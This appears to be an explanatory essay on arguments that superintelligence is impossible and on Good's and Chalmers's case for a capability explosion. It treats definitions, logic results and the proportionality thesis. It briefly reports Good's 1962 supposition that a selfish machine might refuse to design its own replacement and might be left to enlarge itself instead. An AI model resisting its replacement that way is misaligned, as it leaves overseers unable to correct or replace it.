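# Is superintelligence impossible? The arguments against it and the case for a capability explosion

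## What would it mean for superintelligence to be impossible?

Superintelligence is an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in nearly every kind of intellectual work. The modern idea dates from the 1960s. Some philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers have since argued that it is impossible, while others think it will almost inevitably follow once machines can design better machines. Much of the disagreement depends on what "impossible" means. People use it to mean that the idea makes no sense, that the laws of nature rule out such a mind, that humans could never build one, or merely that it would not arrive quickly. Evidence against one of these claims can be irrelevant to another.

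### What counts as superintelligence

The modern discussion starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British statistician Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". A machine that proved theorems better than any mathematician but wrote worse novels than a good novelist would not meet this definition. Good counted the design of machines among the intellectual activities, and from this he derived the intelligence explosion, or capability explosion, a rapid rise in ability that occurs because each generation of machines helps to build a better one.

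Good did not specify how far "far" is. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of Good's argument, defines three levels of machine intelligence, and the premises of Chalmers's own argument lead from each to the next. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his other name for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He uses the mouse comparison because there is no unit for measuring the distance. On his terms, a machine that only runs faster does not become more intelligent.

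The philosopher Nick Bostrom does count speed as a form of superintelligence. His 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in a glossary entry, is close to Good's. It describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

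A copy of an ordinary human mind that ran a million times faster would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but would not even be AI+ by Chalmers's. A sceptic can grant that such a copy is possible and concede very little. Bostrom would answer that any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist, calls that an odd conclusion. If Bostrom is right, though, an argument that people cannot build the quality form directly does not rule out reaching it by way of the speed form.

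For the quality form, it is unclear what a digital mind could do that a patient human could not, since a person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience can carry out every step of any computer program by hand. One reply is that the person might write down the right answer without understanding any of it. That reply leads to a stricter notion, qualitatively superior intelligence, which can do or grasp things that a weaker mind could not, even with unlimited time and notes.

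Politicians now apply the word to much less capable systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US ban on artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Chalmers's plain AI might meet the first test. President Trump went further on 29 September, when he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same systems as the old one, so superintelligence in that sense has existed for decades.

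### Five claims behind one word

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post that "superintelligence is arriving", and by Common Dreams' account in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* he meant the demanding kind. The computer scientist Cal Newport takes the other side. Within a few lines Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that we have no idea how to create such machines, that we do not know whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key innovations still stand in the way. Despite his title, none of this amounts to a claim that superintelligence is impossible. Somebody who does want to make that claim has at least five to choose from:

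1. The concept is incoherent.
2. The concept makes sense, but no such mind can exist.
3. Such a mind could exist, but weaker minds cannot build one.
4. Weaker minds cannot recognise one.
5. One can exist, but it cannot arrive by an explosion.

A "weaker mind" here is a builder or judge whose own ability lies below that of the system it tries to build or assess.

If the concept of superintelligence is incoherent, "far more intelligent than any human" has no definite meaning, just as "north of the North Pole" has none. Chalmers accepts that his labels AI+ and AI++ make no sense without a property that can be compared between systems. The technology writer Kevin Kelly denies that there is any single such property, and the newsletter essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, from Notes from the Circus, makes the related argument that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in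 quantities. If psychologists agreed on a sound scale for people, mice and machines, "far more intelligent than any human" would have a meaning, but there might still be nothing at that point on the scale. Similarly, "a signal faster than light" has a clear meaning, but according to current physics no such signal exists.

The incoherence claim also proves less than it seems to. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss the view that intelligence is a collection of task-specific tricks with no common core. They doubt this view, but add that a machine that had mastered all the human tricks would still be dangerous. That seems right, because a person can drop the word "intelligence" and still worry about a machine that is better than people at persuasion, programming and weapons design.

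The claim that no superintelligent mind can exist implies a limit on intelligence somewhere near the human level. Physics might impose that limit, or the nature of thought might. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human understanding is already universal, so other minds could be faster than ours but could not understand anything that we couldn't in principle understand. If a radio telescope picked up physics lessons from creatures as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice, that would disprove the limit. It would not show that humans can build such a creature, just as the Sun's existence doesn't show that we can build a star.

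The telescope example would not persuade some sceptics, because their claim is about what builders can create. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argues that no computing machine can create another from a higher class than its own. Weaker minds do build stronger performers in at least one small area, since programmers have written chess programs that beat every human, including themselves. But chess is a "complex but delimited" game, in the words of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, and winning at it may differ little in principle from multiplying large numbers faster than a person can. Even if engineers managed the same thing in every area, they would still have trouble recognising their success. If their machine printed a ten-thousand-page argument that no human could follow, they could not tell whether it was a work of genius or a fluent mistake. The chess programmers never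 had this problem, because the rules of chess settle who has won.

The modest claim about recognizing superintelligence is that a weaker judge cannot check superior work. A more radical claim draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we have no grounds to count something as thought or language if we could never interpret it. Recognition might turn out to be easy, since a beginner who loses forty games in a row needs no theory to see that the opponent is better. But we would learn nothing from that about how a superintelligent mind comes about, or how fast.

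Superintelligence could be possible even if an intelligence explosion is not. Chalmers describes how an explosion might fizzle out: a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If that series continued forever, the total gain would level off at about 21%. The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who expect returns to diminish in roughly this way. Engineers could still reach superintelligence slowly, by making small improvements every decade for a thousand years. Chalmers also shows that his argument for an explosion can work with a single capacity, such as programming ability, and doesn't require a general notion of intelligence. An explosion in programming ability therefore wouldn't refute critics who say that "intelligence" names no single quantity.

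If no superintelligent mind can exist, nobody can build one and no explosion can produce one. Proving this would therefore end most of the debate. Proving only that returns diminish would leave nearly all of it open, including the question of risk, because a system far above human ability might be just as hard to control if it took fifty years to build.

### Four ideas from logic and computing

Several of the arguments for impossibility rest on theorems about what programs and proofs can do. They need four ideas.

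In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that is still the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move left and go to state 7". It would be much slower than a laptop, but it can run any program that a laptop can. A problem that no Turing machine can solve is called uncomputable, and faster hardware can't solve it either.

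The standard example is the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The answer is obvious for some programs, such as "print hello, then stop" or "keep adding 1 for ever", but no program can give the correct answer in every case. Suppose that a program H could. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. D loops for ever if H's verdict is "halts", and stops if the verdict is "runs for ever". When D is run on its own text, it does the reverse of whatever H predicts, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct.

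A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single program gives the right answer in every case. Whether a number is even is decidable, but whether a program halts is not. Other questions are undecidable because halting is, such as whether a program ever prints the word *done*. Suppose we remove all the printing from a program and add an instruction to print *done* at the point where it would stop. The altered program prints the word exactly when the original halts, so a perfect detector of *done* would give us a perfect detector of halting, which cannot exist. Undecidability applies to the whole family of cases, and the answer for a particular program may still be obvious.

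In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his incompleteness theorem, which applies to any system of axioms that contains no contradiction, is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list. In every such system there is a statement about whole numbers that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Gödel coded statements and proofs as numbers, so that a sentence about numbers could also be a sentence about proofs. He could then construct a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. So a system without contradictions has no proof of G, and since that is what G states, G is true. Even if we add G as a new axiom, the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own. Chalmers cites the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who concluded from the theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and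 the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that no computing machine could emulate human thought.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million-digit string that repeats 01 has very low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" produces it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since the only way to reproduce it is to write it out. Most strings are like the coin flips, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The first million digits of pi also look patternless, but they have low complexity because a short program prints them.

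No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a few extra lines would make it search through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a billion bits. The resulting program would be shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Kolmogorov complexity comes up in arguments about what a simple builder can make and in measures of intelligence, including one by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that has an upper bound.

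The table assigns the main arguments to the five claims. Lucas and Penrose appear under existence because they argue that a kind of machine is impossible. Their arguments don't rule out a superior biological mind.

| Claim | Main arguments |
|---|---|
| The concept is incoherent | Kelly's many dimensions of intelligence; intelligence as a bundle of task-specific skills |
| No such mind can exist | Deutsch's universality of human understanding; the upper bound on Hutter's measure; Lucas's and Penrose's arguments from Gödel (computing machines only) |
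| Weaker minds cannot build one | Bringsjord's classes of machine; the argument from Kolmogorov complexity |
| Weaker minds cannot recognise one | Davidson's argument from interpretation; the undecidability of questions about what a program will do; the limits of a weaker judge |
| It cannot arrive by an explosion | Thorstad's diminishing returns; bottlenecks in hardware and experiments |

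## What is the case for a capability explosion?

The case for a capability explosion starts from the fact that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work can therefore design better machines than they can. Good published this idea in the 1960s, and Chalmers later restated it as a set of premises that a critic can reject one at a time. Several of his premises are true by definition, but the most important one, about how much a gain in intelligence helps with design, is not, and there is little direct evidence for it.

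### Good's argument

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), which came three years before Good's best-known paper, describes how the process might begin. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard and then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For slightly more, they could build "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with progress far faster than ever before, and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He also saw two ways the plan could fail. Machine intelligence might have a "ceiling", though he thought this unlikely, and a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement. He suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself instead,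 for example by becoming larger.

In 1965 Good argued that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

Chalmers argues that a machine better than its makers at designing machines can also improve on itself. Suppose that people design such a machine, M. M can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. But M is one of the machines that people can design, so M can design a machine more intelligent than M. The same reasoning applies to M's successor, and so on.

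This shows at most that each machine can be better than the last, with no minimum for how much better. If each percentage gain is half the one before, the sequence 100, 110, 115.5, 118.4 keeps rising forever but never reaches 122. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because he needed another premise to get from "ever more intelligent" to "far more intelligent".

### The three premises

Chalmers supplies that premise in an argument that uses his labels AI (human level), AI+ (above every human) and AI++ (superintelligence):

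1. Equivalence: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, then absent defeaters there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These time limits are cautious, but the conclusion would be much less interesting without them. The economist Robin Hanson objected that human intelligence will reach any level anyway, through culture and through the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered that the Flynn effect would add about 90 points in 300 years. That might amount to AI+, but the gain would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

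A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include nuclear war, a law against building AI+, and Good's selfish machine. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because "it will happen unless something prevents it" is true of almost anything. If greater intelligence turned out to be impossible, for example, his argument would be wrong. He admits that a shortage of resources is harder to classify, since it could be a defeater or a sign that the capacity was never there. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines could create more intelligent systems but choose not to. When he raised this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff expected the US government not to prevent AI+, because doing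 so might let a foreign power build it first.

### From a copied brain to something better

The emulation argument is the main support for the equivalence premise. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. We will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The emulation would behave about as intelligently as the original, so it would count as AI.

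Penrose denies that a computer could emulate a brain, because he holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that these processes would still be physical, and that engineers might build a device that uses them. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that even a perfect emulation might have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He has no similar answer to people who believe that a non-physical mind does part of the brain's work. He sees little evidence for that view, but doesn't think the matter is settled.

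Other critics object that an emulation would lack the body or the culture that human intelligence depends on. Chalmers answers that engineers could simulate those too, though this would take more resources. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that building a mind above our own level requires complete knowledge of ourselves. Brute-force emulation would at least reach the human level without that knowledge, as a photocopier can reproduce a page in a language its owner cannot read. Chalmers guessed that good simulations of cells and their connections would take until the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these figures are not science. He also argues from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, but by 2012 he treated that argument as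 secondary.

Chalmers supports the extension premise with the idea of extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then AI+ follows almost by definition. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent.

Emulation has the same problem. Once a copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate does not make it more intelligent. So emulation, the best argument for the equivalence premise, gives little direct support to the extension premise. Chalmers suggests that emulated brains, on faster hardware or in large clusters, could find an extendible method much sooner than we could, or that engineers could modify the emulations. This is plausible, but it assumes that researchers of human ability can find such a method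 given enough time. Machine learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, does not need this intermediate step, because people can improve the learning algorithm and train systems for longer.

### The proportionality thesis

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers uses mathematical induction, the kind of reasoning which shows that a whole row of dominoes will fall if the first one falls and each knocks over the next. Let AI(1) be the first AI+ and AI(0) its creator, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. For every later generation, AI(n+1) is a machine that AI(n) creates and that is more intelligent than AI(n) by at least δ. The argument then runs:

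- If there is AI+, there is an AI(1).
- If there is an AI(n), then absent defeaters there will be an AI(n+1).
- If this continues without end, there will be AI++.

Good's version lacked the fixed minimum gain. Chalmers allows δ to be a ratio and AI++ to be some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, reaching that level takes 49 generations, since 1.1 multiplied by itself 49 times is about 107. The scale has to match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines would improve by a fixed amount each generation rather than a fixed percentage, and the argument could fail only because the scale had changed.

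AI(1) exists by definition, and the last step holds on a suitable scale of intelligence. The remaining claim, that each machine will create a sufficiently better one, depends on the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose AI(1) is 10% more intelligent than AI(0). According to the thesis, the best machine AI(1) can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best AI(0) can design. AI(0) can design AI(1), so AI(1) can design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than itself. Without the thesis, the next gain could be 5%, or zero.

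The thesis doesn't have to hold for every possible mind, or for ever. It is enough if it holds within one family of designs, for one size of gain, over perhaps a hundred generations. Chalmers names three "structural obstacles" that could still prevent this:

- Limits in intelligence space: human intelligence may be at or near the maximum.
- Failure of takeoff: higher intelligence is possible, but people are not at a point from which they can create it.
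- Diminishing returns: people can create something more intelligent than themselves, but the gains shrink from then on.

Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum possible intelligence. He describes the hundred billion or so human minds so far as "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds in Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He cites his arguments for the first two premises as reasons to doubt that takeoff would fail. Designers who make only small improvements might still get stuck on a local peak, where every small change makes the system worse. Chalmers replies that a space with so many dimensions offers many paths upward, and that designers can also "hill-leap" by spotting a promising distant region and going straight to it.

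He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious of the three obstacles, but argues against them on the grounds that small differences in design ability can have large effects. He suggests that Alan Turing's ability differed only a little from an average person's, yet this was enough for Turing to design a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this example much too weak. It comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it cannot show that returns would hold up over a long series of improvements. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that design ability and intelligence are different things. Chalmers could answer the second objection by referring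 to design ability throughout, though it is doubtful that Turing's machines had any. He has no comparable answer to the first. Thorstad's objections remove one reason to believe the proportionality thesis, but they don't show that it is false.

### Infinitely many generations in four years

Chalmers gives an example of how machines could improve without obstacles. A machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor also needs two years' worth of thinking to design the next machine, but it thinks twice as fast, so it finishes in one calendar year. The next generation takes six months, and the one after that three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. If every generation adds 10%, intelligence passes every finite level before the four years are up.

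Now suppose that speed still doubles but the gains in intelligence halve, from 10% to 5%, 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then approaches 1.214 times the first machine's (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × …). The gains add up to 20%, and compounding adds about 1.4 percentage points. The table compares the two cases, with the first machine's intelligence set at 1.

| Generation | Time since the start | Intelligence if every gain is 10% | Intelligence if gains halve |
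|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 years | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 3.875 years | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 4 years less 34 hours | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 4 years less 0.2 microseconds | 107 | 1.21 |

If the gains in intelligence halve with each generation, infinitely many generations still pass within four years, but the resulting machine is unimaginably fast and only about 21% more intelligent than the one that began the process.

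Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If it does, even a fixed gain per generation is enough. In the case with steady gains, the 49th generation would have to do the equivalent of two years' design work on its successor in roughly the time light takes to cross a football pitch. If every generation took two years, 49 of them would take 98 years, however clever the machines became. Steady gains would not count as an explosion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), because its economic model requires the growth rate itself to keep rising.

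Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite version, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it. A large finite rise is much harder to rule out. Suppose every new machine needed a month of building and testing that faster thinking could not shorten. There would no longer be infinitely many generations in four years, but 49 generations would still take only about eight years, provided each one added 10%.

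### Shrinking gains and the superteacher

Chalmers quotes the computer scientist Drew McDermott's objection that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooked a definition, which requires AI(n+1) to exceed AI(n) by at least δ. Machines with ever smaller gains therefore do not belong to the sequence.

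He is right about the definition, but it doesn't settle whether such machines will keep appearing. Chalmers grants that McDermott could deny that they will, and says that the formal point gives no reason to, but the definition gives no reason to accept it either. How quickly the gains shrink also matters. If each generation gained 10% divided by its number, the gains would be 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. They would shrink for ever, yet intelligence would grow without limit. It would take more than 600 generations to double, though, so this growth would not be an explosion.

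McDermott also objected that no method can be extended indefinitely. Chalmers answers that he needs extendible methods only for the small step from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then invent new methods. He adds that even if better algorithms soon ran out, speed and numbers might be enough. A being that did in one second what took hundreds of geniuses five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. This reply is odd because his definitions exclude speed from intelligence, though he concedes that the boundary between the two is hard to draw. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on the proportionality thesis.

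A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley objected to Good's argument with a parallel one. Suppose we teach somebody to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so this "superteacher" could train somebody better still, who could do the same in turn. The result would be a "teaching explosion" that made present-day education look feeble. Good's argument has the same form, so if the teaching argument is unconvincing, form alone cannot make Good's convincing.

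Chalmers suggests several reasons the parody may fail. We can train ordinary teachers, but no simple extension of that training obviously produces a superteacher. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Limits on the human brain's capacity may also make diminishing returns inevitable. This last point does separate the two cases, because engineers can give a machine more memory and processors, while a teacher can't increase the capacity of a pupil's brain. But the point about 10% concerns the proportionality thesis, and a defender of Good still has to explain why that thesis would hold for designing machines if it fails for teaching people.

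### The argument without "intelligence"

A critic may think that general intelligence doesn't exist, so Chalmers offers a version of the argument that needs only two specific capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity we care about, and a large enough increase in G can always produce some increase in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

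Let G(x) be the amount of G that system x has, and G′(x) the highest amount in any system that x could create. Two conditions have to hold. First, G′ must be greater than G for us, so that we can build a system with more G than we have. Second, G′ must rise at least in proportion to G in the systems that follow. If our first machine has 1.1 times our level of G, it can then create one with at least 1.21 times our level, and so on as before. H can grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, reaching it takes 73 generations instead of 49.

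According to *The Singularity, Again*, Block suggested in a discussion of the argument that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. The new version of the argument can still work if he is right, because only one trick has to amplify itself. But the other tricks might not improve with it, so programming ability could soar while the ability to solve scientific problems or wage war hardly changed. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and treats its size as an open question. He points out that the link between capacities can be indirect. For example, better designers may not be any happier, but they may be better at designing happy systems.

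This version doesn't rely on general intelligence, but it adds a premise about correlation. It keeps the proportionality thesis, which is now part of what makes G self-amplifying.

### What each impossibility argument has to deny

The five impossibility claims conflict with different parts of the argument. The table separately lists arguments that are only about machines, such as those of Lucas and Penrose.

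| Claim | What it has to deny |
|---|---|
| The concept is incoherent | That we can compare systems by intelligence. To block the second version, also that some self-amplifying G brings along an H that we care about |
| No such mind can exist | The extension premise, if the limit is at the human level. The amplification premise, if it is somewhat higher |
| No machine can match a human mind | The equivalence premise |
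| Weaker minds cannot build one | The extension premise, if people cannot build AI+. The amplification premise, if the barrier comes later |
| Weaker minds cannot recognise one | None of the premises |
| It cannot arrive by an explosion | The proportionality thesis, or the "soon after" in the amplification premise |

Denying the equivalence premise may not be enough to defeat the argument. Chalmers notes that the process could start below the human level, with a system much less intelligent than a person overall but good at designing better systems. A critic would also have to claim that any such series of systems stalls before it reaches the human level. Bringsjord objects that no computing machine can create one of a higher class, but this matters only if superintelligence requires a machine of a higher class.

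AI++ could exist without anybody being able to tell, so failure to recognise a superintelligence is compatible with every premise. That failure would become an obstacle if designers had to recognise improvements in order to make them. A machine that couldn't tell a better successor from a merely more persuasive one might choose the wrong design, and then its extra intelligence would not proportionately improve what it could build.

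## Can minds be ranked as more or less intelligent?

The argument for an explosion compares each machine's intelligence with its maker's. Several critics object that such comparisons make no sense, because "intelligence" covers many different abilities that nobody knows how to add up. They are right that no single scale ranks all minds. But one mind can still be better than another at everything that matters to people, and that is enough to make superintelligence a coherent idea.

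### Many abilities and no ladder

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He thinks people wrongly imagine intelligence as a single quantity like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses further up and superintelligence beyond the top of the scale. He compares this to the old belief in a ladder of evolution with humans on the top rung. Bacteria have been evolving for as long as our ancestors have, so a more accurate diagram puts every living species on the rim of the same circle. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence either. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, though it is much worse than us at most other things. Kelly expects machines to surpass us in many dimensions but thinks "no one entity will do all we do better".

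The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more precise in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Turning this capacity into one number means sorting the countless goals and environments into types, deciding how much each type counts, and combining the results. Equally sensible methods might give the same system very different scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas but prone in others to errors that few people would make.

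People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists measure this common factor as a number called g. The psychologist Steven Pinker defends g as a way to study differences between people, but in comments on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog he calls it "completely irrelevant to AI". That seems right, since abilities that go together in one species may not go together in a machine. Language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, but nobody concludes from this alone that they can do everything the average person can. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, expected an algorithm to reach an IQ of 300, or the highest possible score, before long. He doubted that "intelligence" was a helpful word for thinking about the dangers of AI, though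 he worried about technology whose behaviour we can't predict.

### Better at everything without a single scale

Suppose that two people and a machine take tests in three kinds of work.

| | Diagnosing illness | Proving theorems | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 85 |

If every test counts equally, Ben leads Ada with an average of 61.7 to 60. If diagnosis counts double, Ada leads 65 to 58.8. We can't tell from anything about Ada or Ben which weighting is correct, so there may be no fact about which of them is more intelligent. But the machine beats both of them on every test, so it comes first however we weight the tests. Mathematicians call this a partial order, meaning that only some pairs can be ranked. Kelly's animals show that many pairs of minds can't be ranked, but it doesn't follow that no pair can be.

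In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) uses this idea to define greater intelligence as an increase along one or more dimensions without a decrease along any other. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to be far ahead of people only in "virtually all domains of interest". He had mentioned that bats, calculators and chess programs already outperform us in narrow domains, so Kelly's squirrel is not a counterexample to his definition. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. They require a superintelligence to be much better than any human at almost every problem of either kind where much better performance is possible.

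The words "virtually" and "almost" allow for tests on which the machine does worse. Suppose we add a fourth test, comforting a frightened child, on which Ada and Ben each score 30 and the machine scores 10. The weights then matter again, but much less than they did between Ada and Ben, because the fourth test would have to count more than four times as much as each of the others before either person overtook the machine. "Bigger" is vague in the same way as "more intelligent". It could refer to a city's area, its population or its number of bus routes, but London is bigger than Ely on all of them.

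A partial order can establish that the machine is better, but not that it is far better. The gap between test scores of 95 and 80 means little, since an examiner could widen or narrow it by changing the questions. We could still measure the distance task by task, for example by how often the machine wins, or by how many people it would take, working for how many years, to match its results. The proportionality thesis is more demanding because it involves comparing the sizes of successive gains. Someone who doubts that general intelligence can be measured in amounts can still use Chalmers's version with the two capacities G and H.

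Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better than us makes sense only if "better at everything" makes sense. It is therefore a claim about which machines can exist, not an objection to the concept of superintelligence. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything cannot match specialised machines at their own jobs. This is true when resources are fixed and the design is already as good as it can be. Even then, a machine could beat people at everything without being the best possible machine at anything. When designs can still improve, a general machine can overtake older specialised ones. A modern phone takes better photographs than an early digital camera and does sums faster than an early pocket calculator. A general system could also contain specialists, and run a chess program whenever it needed to play chess.

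### The no-free-lunch theorem

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence does not exist and that a theorem proves it. The theorem is one of several "no free lunch" results by David Wolpert and William Macready, who published it in 1997. It concerns a finite set of possible solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f is any rule that gives each solution a score. A search algorithm tries solutions one at a time, never repeats one, and may use the scores it has seen to choose what to try next. For any two such algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, and any sequence d of m scores:

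Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

Here P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a obtains exactly the sequence of scores d in its first m tries on problem f. Each sum counts every possible problem once. Since the two sums are equal for every sequence of scores, the two algorithms have the same average performance by any measure based on those scores, even if one is cleverly designed and the other guesses at random.

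A small game shows where this result comes from. Three boxes stand in a row, and each either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Carla and Dev may each open two boxes. Carla always opens the left box and the right box. Dev opens the left box first, then the middle box if he found a coin and the right box if he didn't. If they play all eight arrangements, each finds eight coins in total. Choosing the second box based on the first doesn't help Dev, because whatever he finds in the left box, each of the other boxes holds a coin in half of the arrangements that are still possible.

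If we remove the arrangement coin, empty, coin, then coins never have a gap between them. Carla would have found two coins there and Dev only one, so over the remaining seven arrangements Dev finds seven coins and Carla six. Dev's method relies on coins tending to lie next to each other, which they didn't when all eight arrangements counted equally. The two methods still tie on some smaller collections, such as the three arrangements with exactly one coin, but only because shuffling the boxes leaves the collection the same. Once the problems have a pattern that depends on position, one method can be better than another.

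Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He points out that if all sequences of coin flips were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next flip. In the real world, the past is a guide to the future. He then describes four ways to predict a sequence of heads and tails, each more general than the one before:

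- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance. It is perfect for a coin with that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this comes to about 67%. The rule can learn any fixed bias, and after a couple of hundred flips of the 73% coin it predicts about as well as the fixed rule.
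- A human also notices that HTTHTTHTT repeats. Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads.
- Solomonoff induction considers every pattern that a program can produce and gives more weight to shorter programs. No computer can carry it out in full, but an ideal device that could would eventually learn any such pattern.

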